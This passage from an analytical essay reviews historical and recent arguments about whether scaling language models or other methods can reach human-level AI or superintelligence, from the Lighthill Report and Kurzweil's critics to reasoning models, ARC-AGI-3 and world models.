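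Programmers avoided the combinatorial explosion by giving a program rules of thumb, such as which chess moves are seldom worth considering. But those rules came from people who understood the particular problem, and they were no help with other problems. Lighthill could therefore argue that any program fast enough for realistic problems would not be general.

This was a strong objection to the programs of the time, but it was not new. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, and AI researchers had been looking for ways to reduce the search ever since. McCarthy objected to Lighthill's classification itself because it had no place for what he considered AI's main scientific task, studying information and problem-solving apart from any application and from how animals do it. Lighthill had defined the middle of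 the field as a bridge between applications and the study of animals, so he could hardly justify it except by what it contributed to them.

The Council published the survey in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), with replies by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, the computer scientist Roger Needham, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Donald Michie, who both worked on AI at Edinburgh. The replies had less influence than the survey. The Council reduced its support, and British AI research shrank to a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Large-scale public funding returned only in 1983, with the government's Alvey Programme, after Japan had announced an ambitious computing project.

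Lighthill also predicted that within 25 years category A would become ordinary engineering, category C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon category B. They had not abandoned it by 1998. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. That result partly supports Lighthill, because Deep Blue was useful only for chess and combined enormous searches on special hardware with a great deal of chess knowledge that people had supplied.

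His dilemma holds only if people have to supply the knowledge for each new problem. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat a leading professional at Go, a game with far more possible moves than chess. Its neural networks had learned from human games and from play against itself which moves to consider, so it searched only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The following year DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. These programs show that a program can learn its own rules of thumb, but success at board games, which have fixed rules and clear winners, doesn't show that learning can make search manageable in the wider world.

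Lighthill had defined category B mainly by its aim, general-purpose intelligence, but his objection was to one way of pursuing it, blind search. The combinatorial explosion affects anything that searches blindly, including a brain. People can still plan journeys and solve unfamiliar problems, so there must be some way to limit it.

### Allen and Greaves on the complexity of the brain

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued only about a date. In "The Singularity Isn't Near", which *MIT Technology Review* published in October 2011, they disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that the Singularity would arrive around 2045. They did not call it impossible. In a passage that the web page *Existential risk from AI* reprints, they supposed that it "might one day occur" but thought it would be "a very long time coming". In an outline of their argument,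 AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the reasoning starts from the need for software:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get this software, people need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or something equivalent that they build from scratch.
3. A detailed understanding of the brain is unlikely by 2045, because it would take a massive acceleration of scientific progress.

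If the other two possibilities are equally unlikely by then, the conclusion about 2045 follows. This argument is better than the usual inference from the failure of one route because the alternatives are explicit, so it is clear what else has to be shown.

The most original part of Allen and Greaves's argument is what they called the complexity brake. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that each technical advance helps to produce the next, so that progress is exponential. The Dish's blog post *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his claim that the twenty-first century will bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the rate when he was writing. Allen and Greaves replied that the closer neuroscientists look, the more variation they find among neurons, so that understanding the brain's structure is, in the words The Dish quotes, "getting harder as we learn more". Progress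 towards a scientific theory of thinking therefore doesn't follow a regular schedule, even though computer speed may.

Allen and Greaves thought that the brake would also slow attempts to duplicate a brain. Besides a map of its wiring, engineers would need to know how the neurons respond to one another and change over time. As for building intelligence from scratch, they pointed out that AI programs had performed well within narrow limits but broken down outside them. Such a program would not infer, for instance, that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance.

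Kurzweil answered in the same magazine within days. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he was parodying, and had cited only an essay from 2001. Three of his arguments went to the substance:

- The brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen feared, because the genome contains it. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of information, or about 50 million once one removes the repetition. The brain must therefore consist largely of a limited number of patterns that occur again and again.
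- Software improves as well as hardware. On one benchmark for a common type of planning problem, the solution became 43 million times faster in 15 years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000.
- Not all AI knowledge is hand-written. IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* that February, had drawn its knowledge from 200 million pages of ordinary text.

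The genome argument is weaker than it looks. A genome works only inside a living cell and a growing body, and short instructions can produce something very hard to understand, just as a few lines of computer code can produce results that baffle mathematicians. The benchmark shows that algorithms can improve quickly when the problem is already well defined, which human thought is not. Watson was the most relevant example, because it had nothing to do with understanding the brain.

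Kurzweil still expected brain research to guide the design of intelligent machines, and he denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, accepted simulation without understanding and relied on scanning technology to achieve it. Chalmers later gave Aleksander much the same answer. Copying a brain may not require a theory of thinking, but it does require knowing which details of the neurons matter, and the complexity brake could slow that research too. A commenter on *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a forum discussion of the article, objected instead that Allen had treated replicating human intelligence as a prerequisite for a Singularity. The commenter also guessed that by the time an AI could make the inference about the tightrope walker, "Strong AI is likely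 not to be far off".

AI has advanced without a detailed theory of how the brain thinks. In 2012, a year after the exchange, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and later networks learned to translate, converse and write programs. Their designers borrowed a few general ideas from the brain and did not write out the knowledge by hand. Language models now make the tightrope inference easily. Allen and Greaves may well have been right that a scientific understanding of the brain was decades away. But they were wrong to judge the from-scratch possibility by the brittle programs of the day, without considering what a network might learn from enough data. This weakens their case for a late date but doesn't show that Kurzweil's date is right, since 2045 is still 19 years away and people still dispute how far language models can go.

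### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that building human-level AI by machine learning is computationally intractable. They believe this project has displaced one of AI's early purposes, helping psychologists develop theories of the mind, and they want the field to return to it. An intractable problem has solutions in principle, but the resources needed to find them grow impractically fast as the problem gets larger. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to complete in practice.

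The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example is a pair: a situation s, which she encodes as a string of n binary digits, and something a human might do in it, b. The pairs come from a probability distribution D. For each situation, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like, and B is the set of all behaviours. Van Rooij and colleagues call her problem AI-by-Learning:

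- **Given:** a way of sampling from D, and a limit K on the length of the program.
- **Task:** find a program no longer than K, for an algorithm A, such that with probability at least δ(n)

  Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The quantities δ(n) and ε(n) may be small, but they must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. This means Ingenia must have a reasonable chance of finding a program that does slightly better than guessing.

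Ingenia has other advantages too. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so that a suitable program exists, and they allow that this program may run quickly. Real engineers have none of these guarantees. The argument is that if the problem is intractable even for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for them.

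The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of inputs, each paired with a single binary digit, and guarantees that either some short, efficient program predicts the digit perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. Although the two cases are very different, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would give fast methods for a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

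Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, as if they were situations and human behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples, and repeat the whole procedure enough times to make a mistake unlikely.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.
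5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if the usual belief about NP-hard problems is correct. So M does not exist.

They call the result the Ingenia Theorem and conclude from it that any AI engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single broad capacity such as language or reasoning. On their account, present systems are "decoys" that seem human only until someone tests them rigorously, and claims that human-level AI is inevitable are therefore false.

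The paper's introduction argues only against building AGI by machine learning, but its abstract and conclusion call creating human-like or human-level minds intractable without limiting the method. In ScienceBlog's report on the paper, Guest kept to the narrower claim that there will never be enough computing power to create AGI "using machine learning". A contributor to a scholars' mailing list, in Humanist Discussion Group's *AI and ML*, also took the result to be about machine learning and found no fault in the proof, though he admitted that complexity theory was not his strong point. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch language-studies site, reported a talk by van Rooij in which the theorem was qualified to say that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

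Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the gap in the second step of the proof. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he observes that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly in the proof. There is no contradiction if a method learns human behaviour very well but fails on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have no connection with human behaviour.

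The proof does establish that no method can quickly learn every pattern that a short, efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known a similar result since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares going from the proof's result to a claim about human behaviour with a mistake about logic puzzles. The general SAT problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a set of logical conditions, is NP-hard. But puzzles in which each condition mentions only two variables are easy, so it would be wrong to call them hard just because they belong to the larger class.

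He also shows that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions elsewhere. The proof uses no fact about human behaviour, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and conclude that no machine can feasibly learn to classify them. Machines have done so since 2012. The same substitution would rule out learning even a task as simple as telling dark images from bright ones. Either the proof has a flaw or it uses "intractable" in a different sense than it appears to.

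Real behaviour is highly structured. Chess players obey the rules of chess, for example, and people seldom produce random strings of letters. A learning method can exploit these regularities if it starts with suitable expectations, called inductive biases. The first networks to succeed with photographs had a design that suited natural images. Whether any design suits human behaviour as a whole is an open question that the theorem does not address.

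Van Rooij defended the treatment of D in a 2023 post, before the paper appeared in the journal. Guerzhoy, who cites the post, takes her to be stressing that D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. He replies that this requirement is too weak because it still allows data scrambled with a cryptographic function, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything like that.

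A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out algorithms, including cryptographic ones, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as anything else. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long calculations, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. He adds that people may only ever carry out algorithms they already know, in which case the data could include the instructions too. He grants that hiding the crucial information can always make learning impossible, as when a person encrypts messages with a secret key. A repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters.

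Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, and children provide an informal reason to agree with it. Every child learns to behave like a human being, partly by watching other people. Unlike Ingenia, children have inherited biases and can act and receive correction, but their success shows that human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution to every learner. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program generates human behaviour. A learner that started close enough to that program would have an easy task, and no theorem about arbitrary distributions can show that engineers will never build such a learner.

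Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, a point they can make without a theorem. People who call an invention inevitable need to argue that it is feasible, and a run of recent successes is not enough to show that.

Even a sound version of the theorem would apply only to systems that learn to imitate people from samples of what people do. It would not rule out whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, or machines that learn from the results of their own actions without human examples, as AlphaZero did. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require human likeness, only skill at designing machines.

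### Authors and readers

Readers of *Perceptrons* did most of the overgeneralizing. Minsky and Papert presented their remark about multilayer networks as a guess, although "sterile" was a strong word for leaders of a rival approach to use about a question they had hardly studied. Lighthill has less of an excuse, because he himself turned an objection to blind search into a forecast that researchers would give up on general intelligence, so the Council could cut its support without misreading him.

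Allen and Greaves limited their conclusion to a date, and their readers mostly respected this. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, for example, presented the article as a caution about when the Singularity would come. Allen and Greaves dismissed one of the alternatives they had listed too quickly, but in doing so they misjudged the evidence, and their argument at least showed where to look for that evidence. In the 2024 case, the authors overreached twice. They extended a result about arbitrary data to human behaviour and then, in the abstract, extended a conclusion about machine learning to every way of creating a human-level mind. The contributor to the Humanist list, who accepted the proof, described its scope more accurately than the abstract did.

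## If scaling up language models falls short, does superintelligence fall with it?

The best-known critics of scaling do not think so. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever all expect larger language models to fall short, and each has helped found a company that is trying to reach human-level AI or beyond by other means. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also wants a different kind of AI. The Singularity could still happen even if all four are right about language models. Their arguments are more relevant to when it might happen, because forecasts of superintelligence within a few years usually assume that something close to today's methods will be enough.

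### What scaling laws predict

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, it does this for trillions of tokens, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model's error on each of those tokens, called its loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to that token.

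In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that the average loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody's writing is fully predictable. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.81. This reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of choosing among about 6.9 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 6.1.

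The formula therefore implies diminishing returns. Scaling can shrink only the last two terms, and halving them takes a hundredfold increase in computing power. If a much larger model is only slightly better, its performance may still match the law exactly.

Developers also can't use the formula to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do, so they have to train it and find out. It also doesn't show whether better prediction of human writing would lead far past human ability. Imitation need not stop at the human level, because text also records things its writers could not have foreseen, such as the results of experiments. But Hoffmann and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, which leaves open how far that ability carries over to invention. The formula also assumes there is enough text to train on, and the supply of human writing is limited.

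### The case against language models

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he said that the industry was betting hundreds of billions on language models reaching human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble to give* summarises his reasons. One is that a language model produces text one token at a time, so its errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

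P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, P, the chance that an answer contains no errors, is 37 per cent for a thousand tokens and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand tokens. But this assumes errors are independent and permanent. The formula doesn't apply to a model that notices a mistake and goes back, as today's models often do when they work through a problem in writing.

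LeCun's other main reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that text describes the physical world only indirectly. A model that has learned from text has never had to predict what will happen when a cup slides off a table, and LeCun often says that AI still lacks the common sense of a cat. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours because she already knows how solid objects behave, while a system without that knowledge may need millions of simulated miles.

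LeCun believes that human-level machine intelligence is possible, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) reports his view that human-level or superhuman intelligence requires systems that can model how the real world works. His criticism of language models varies in strength. In Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says that human-level AI will not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), which leaves open that they could contribute. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he told *Wired* in 2026 that they would not lead there "at all". By June, in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I.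 Race* (2026), he was calling better language models a possible path but "kind of a slow way". This last remark objects to the speed of the route and does not rule out its success.

Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to gain more reward. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Developers often cite the essay in defence of scaling, but Sutton himself thinks language models may turn out to illustrate both halves of it. They absorbed enormous amounts of computing power, and they depend on a finite stock of human writing. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he gives three connected objections:

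- A language model learns what a person would say in a situation, which is different from learning what will happen.
- It has no goal in the outside world, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong.
- It does not learn from the results of its actions once people are using it.

Patel replied that developers can train a language model further with reinforcement learning, as they did with models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known, whereas the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned. The blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* accuses him of a kind of essentialism, in which people insist that language models can never do something and ignore examples of models doing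 it. That criticism is fair when applied to his claim about goals, which he had already qualified. It doesn't answer his complaint about learning, because the weights of a typical model stay fixed while people use it.

Yet Sutton is more certain of superintelligence than many people who build language models. He told Patel that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that "We will reach superintelligence". Since nobody controls the whole world and the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power, he concludes that AI or augmented humans will inevitably take over from people as they are now. He offers little evidence that researchers will succeed, beyond his confidence in them. Still, anyone who uses his case against language models to argue that there will be no Singularity is relying on someone who considers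 it almost certain.

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and now runs Safe Superintelligence Inc. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies knew that more data and computing power would reliably give better results. He thinks the field now has to return to research, and he predicts that current methods will "go some distance and then peter out". The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements without stalling, but "something important" will still be missing.

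Sutskever thinks language models lack the ability to generalise. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks language models resemble the first. He sees human learning as proof that a better method exists, since people learn mathematics and programming quickly although evolution cannot have prepared them for either. This is the argument Moravec made from birds, applied to learning instead of flight. Sutskever also mentions a possible obstacle that worried Vinge in 1993, which is that neurons may do more computing than researchers think. He expects a system that can learn as well as a human, and then become superhuman, within 5 to 20 years.

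Marcus has long argued that neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples but become unreliable further away, and that they lack explicit models of the world that a program could consult and correct. In a 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that scaling would not fix these problems and that AI also needs symbolic methods. He accepts that human-level AI is possible. He is less committed than the other three to the idea of a successor far beyond that level, but his objection is still to one method of building AI.

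### What the AAAI survey asked

Most AI researchers apparently shared these doubts in early 2025. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field. The work included a survey of the wider community that received 475 responses, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

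Journalists reported the right figure but changed the question. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrows it to language models, though the article keeps the broader wording. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* describes it as a question about adding computing power and data, which is close to the original. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* is furthest from the original, because a respondent could consider current approaches an essential but incomplete part of the answer rather than the wrong path.

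The survey question's key term, "current approaches", is vague. Some respondents may have taken it to mean pretraining on text, and others everything researchers were doing in 2024, including the reinforcement learning that soon proved important. The question also set no deadline and was not about superintelligence.

The 475 respondents were also not a random sample. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Only 31 per cent answered the questions on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical environment), and AAAI warns in its 2025 report that this group selected itself. If the AGI questions worked the same way, the 76 per cent is a share of those who chose to answer them, not of all 475.

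Other parts of the report show that this scepticism had little to do with doubts about machine intelligence in general. According to The Decoder, about 60 per cent of respondents thought that at least half of the methods needed for human-like reasoning would have to be symbolic, so they had an alternative in mind. The chapter on embodied AI concludes that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to agents with human-level performance "or beyond".

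### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A few months later, critics gained apparent experimental support. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 discs need 255 moves and 15 need 32,767.

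Ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Both failed completely past a certain difficulty. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues inferred that the models had limits that longer reasoning would not overcome.

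Alex Lawsen wrote the first widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the help of a language model and partly as a joke. He later acknowledged mistakes in it, but two of its points were sound. First, a river-crossing puzzle with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three has no solution, and the Apple team had counted failure to solve such puzzles against the models. Second, writing out tens of thousands of moves can exceed a model's output limit. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models could write one.

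Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the experiments more carefully. Once they removed the impossible river crossings, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. But the models still began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight discs, even when they could work in stages. Eight discs require 255 moves, which is not too long a list to print, so part of the Apple result still holds.

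In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, making 1,048,575 moves without an error. They called a model several times for each move and chose the move by vote. Voting makes errors much rarer, which answers the claim that errors must accumulate. The result is weaker evidence about planning, because the researchers had already supplied the rule for choosing each move.

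Marcus called the Apple paper a possible "knockout blow", but he added that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs, and that other kinds of neural network might eventually do better. He was right to qualify the claim. The experiments give reason to doubt that certain models can reliably carry out long procedures unaided, but they did not test a model that could run its own programs, let alone another method of building AI.

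### From pretraining to reasoning

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that leading laboratories were getting less than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's next big model, which it later released as GPT-4.5, had apparently improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor. A month later Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet.

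By then OpenAI had already previewed o1, its first reasoning model. Developers make such a model by adding a second stage of training to a pretrained language model. A common version works as follows:

1. The model receives a problem with an answer that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code that has to pass tests.
2. It writes many attempts, each with its working.
3. The program gives each attempt a reward r, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
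4. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. It makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable, in proportion to (r − average)/standard deviation.

Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because training reinforces whatever reasoning led to right answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method to one of its pretrained models and published the results in January 2025. The share of problems the model solved on its first attempt at a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 16 to 71 per cent.

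Reasoning models also do better when they use more computing power to answer. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in the same competition when it gave one answer to each, and 83 per cent when it wrote 64 answers to each and submitted the most common one. GPT-4o, a language model without this training, solved 12 per cent.

Developers now had two new ways to use computing power, and at first both improved results more than a larger pretraining run would have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was the better model. Epoch did not expect this to last, because reinforcement learning would soon need much larger runs too.

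Progress did not slow overall. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests on a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, followed by o1 with 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 with 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra with 167 in September 2026. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. We can't conclude that general intelligence grew at this rate, because the scale has no natural unit and favours questions with definite answers, which suit the new training. But the scores do show that the reports of November 2024 did not mark the beginning of a plateau.

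ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to what Sutton and Sutskever have in mind. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so the player has to discover by experiment what each action does and how to win. People can solve all the games. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

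On the same day, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra with a different harness, the software that shows a model each screen and manages the record of its earlier moves. Astra's 62.7 per cent comes from the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score comes from a harness with record-keeping features that OpenAI designed, so comparing it with the July figure would exaggerate the progress. Even so, the like-for-like scores rose enormously in six months, which counts against the claim that language models can't cope with unfamiliar situations. The rise doesn't refute Sutton's point about learning, since a model can keep notes during a game and retain nothing afterwards. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

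### A new route or the old one?

Who was right depends on what counts as the route, and "scaling language models" has at least three meanings in this dispute.

| Meaning of "the route" | What has happened so far | Who was right |
|---|---|---|
| Ever larger pretraining runs on human text | Developers shifted much of their effort elsewhere after 2024 | Mostly the critics |
| Language models with more computing power, however developers use it | Scores kept rising quickly through September 2026 | The developers, so far |
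| Any system that stops learning when training ends | Still the normal practice, with rapid gains | Undecided |

Even the first verdict needs some qualification. The scaling law never predicted large gains from a tenfold increase in computing power, and Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. He also described the change as a move "from one type of scaling to a different type of scaling", then doubted whether "scaling" was the right word.

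There is a good case for calling reasoning models a new method, because they learn from the results of their own attempts. Sutton has defended this principle for decades, and AlphaZero was built on it. But reasoning models also continue the earlier approach, because learning this way only works well for a model that has already learned a great deal from text. Otherwise hardly any attempts at hard problems would succeed, and there would be nothing to reward. On balance, reasoning models look like a new stage on an existing route. In 2024 it was reasonable to forecast that pretraining alone would fall short, but the inference that progress towards human-level AI would therefore stall was wrong. As with *Perceptrons*, the limitation was real, but researchers found a method it didn't apply to.

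The change has also let nearly everyone claim to have been right. Reinforcement learning is Sutton's field, and Marcus has pointed out that models that write and run programs are using symbolic tools. Both have a point, but neither can then treat the success of these models as irrelevant to his case against the language models inside them.

### Reasons to expect slowing

High scores hide a good deal of unreliability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted by how long a skilled person would take. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, this was about 12 hours. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple way to convert such figures into stricter ones. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, it completes a task of length t with probability

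P = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the length it completes half the time. For a 12-hour h, the agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of under four hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. Few employers would give important work to someone with that record. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

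Ord's formula is LeCun's with time in place of tokens, so LeCun's account of how errors accumulate may be roughly right in form. But he treated this accumulation as a permanent limit, and the error rate has kept falling. Estimates from 2026 suggest that these task lengths double about every four months, although METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models precisely, so nobody can say exactly how far the trend has continued.

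A deeper problem is that reinforcement learning needs a reward. A program can check a proof or run tests on code, but no program can reliably judge a business strategy, a friendship or the choice of a research question. Sutskever thinks this helps explain why models do so well on tests and then disappoint in use. He says companies choose what to train on by taking inspiration from the tests they want to do well in. This would hardly matter if skills spread easily between tasks, so the objection depends on his complaint that models generalise poorly.

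A right-or-wrong score at the end of a long attempt also gives the model at most one bit of information to learn from, however many thousands of tokens it has written, whereas pretraining corrects it at every token. From charts that OpenAI published, Ord estimated that increasing reinforcement learning 10,000-fold improves a model about as much as letting it do a hundred times more computing when it answers. Developers could afford the early gains because they had spent so little on reinforcement learning that multiplying it by ten added little to the total budget. Once it takes up as much computing power as pretraining, another factor of ten means spending several times the whole budget. More computing at the time of answering is also expensive, because the company pays for it again with every question.

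For these reasons Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. It is too early to test this forecast. His reasoning about costs is sound, but the forecast assumes that researchers won't find much more efficient ways to use the same computing power. They might, particularly if AI systems speed up the research. Even if progress slowed, it would continue from a much higher level than in 2024. Ord's forecast concerns the pace of current methods, so it is evidence against the shortest timelines but not against other routes to superintelligence.

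### What the critics would build instead

A **world model** predicts what will happen next, including what will follow from an action, so that a system can compare possible actions before choosing one. LeCun's preferred design compresses a video scene into a more abstract description and predicts how that will change, rather than predicting every pixel, because most of the detail is unpredictable. In June 2025 his group at Meta published V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories it had never encountered, and it succeeded in 65 to 80 per cent of trials at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down elsewhere. That is good evidence that the method teaches a machine something about physical objects from little robot data, but moving objects is a long way from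 reasoning about chemistry or designing another AI. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised 1.03 billion dollars, but he has set no date for its planned "universal world model".

Sutton wants world models too, but he denies that language models contain one. Patel thinks language models are the best world models anyone has built. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton claims that no system has learned a model of its world and then planned with it. This is too strong, since DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of chess and Go without being told the rules, and used it to plan. Sutton's colleague Khurram Javed makes the better claim that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered for itself.

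**Continual learning.** Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, aims to build systems that keep learning while people use them. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples erases what a network learned earlier. Javed says that the coding company Cursor partly avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model in large batches, but an assistant that learns from one person doesn't have that much data. Oak Lab proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most of the old knowledge barely changes, and continually adding new units with random weights to restore the variety lost in training.

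Sutton and colleagues tested using fresh units, a method they call continual backpropagation, in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained an ordinary network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the two-thousandth because it gradually lost the ability to learn. Networks with fresh units kept that ability. The experiment identifies a real defect and a remedy, but in networks far smaller than a modern language model. Javed also thinks developers could not add the full method to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. Sutskever, too, wants a system that learns on the job, but he has not published his method, so outsiders cannot judge it.

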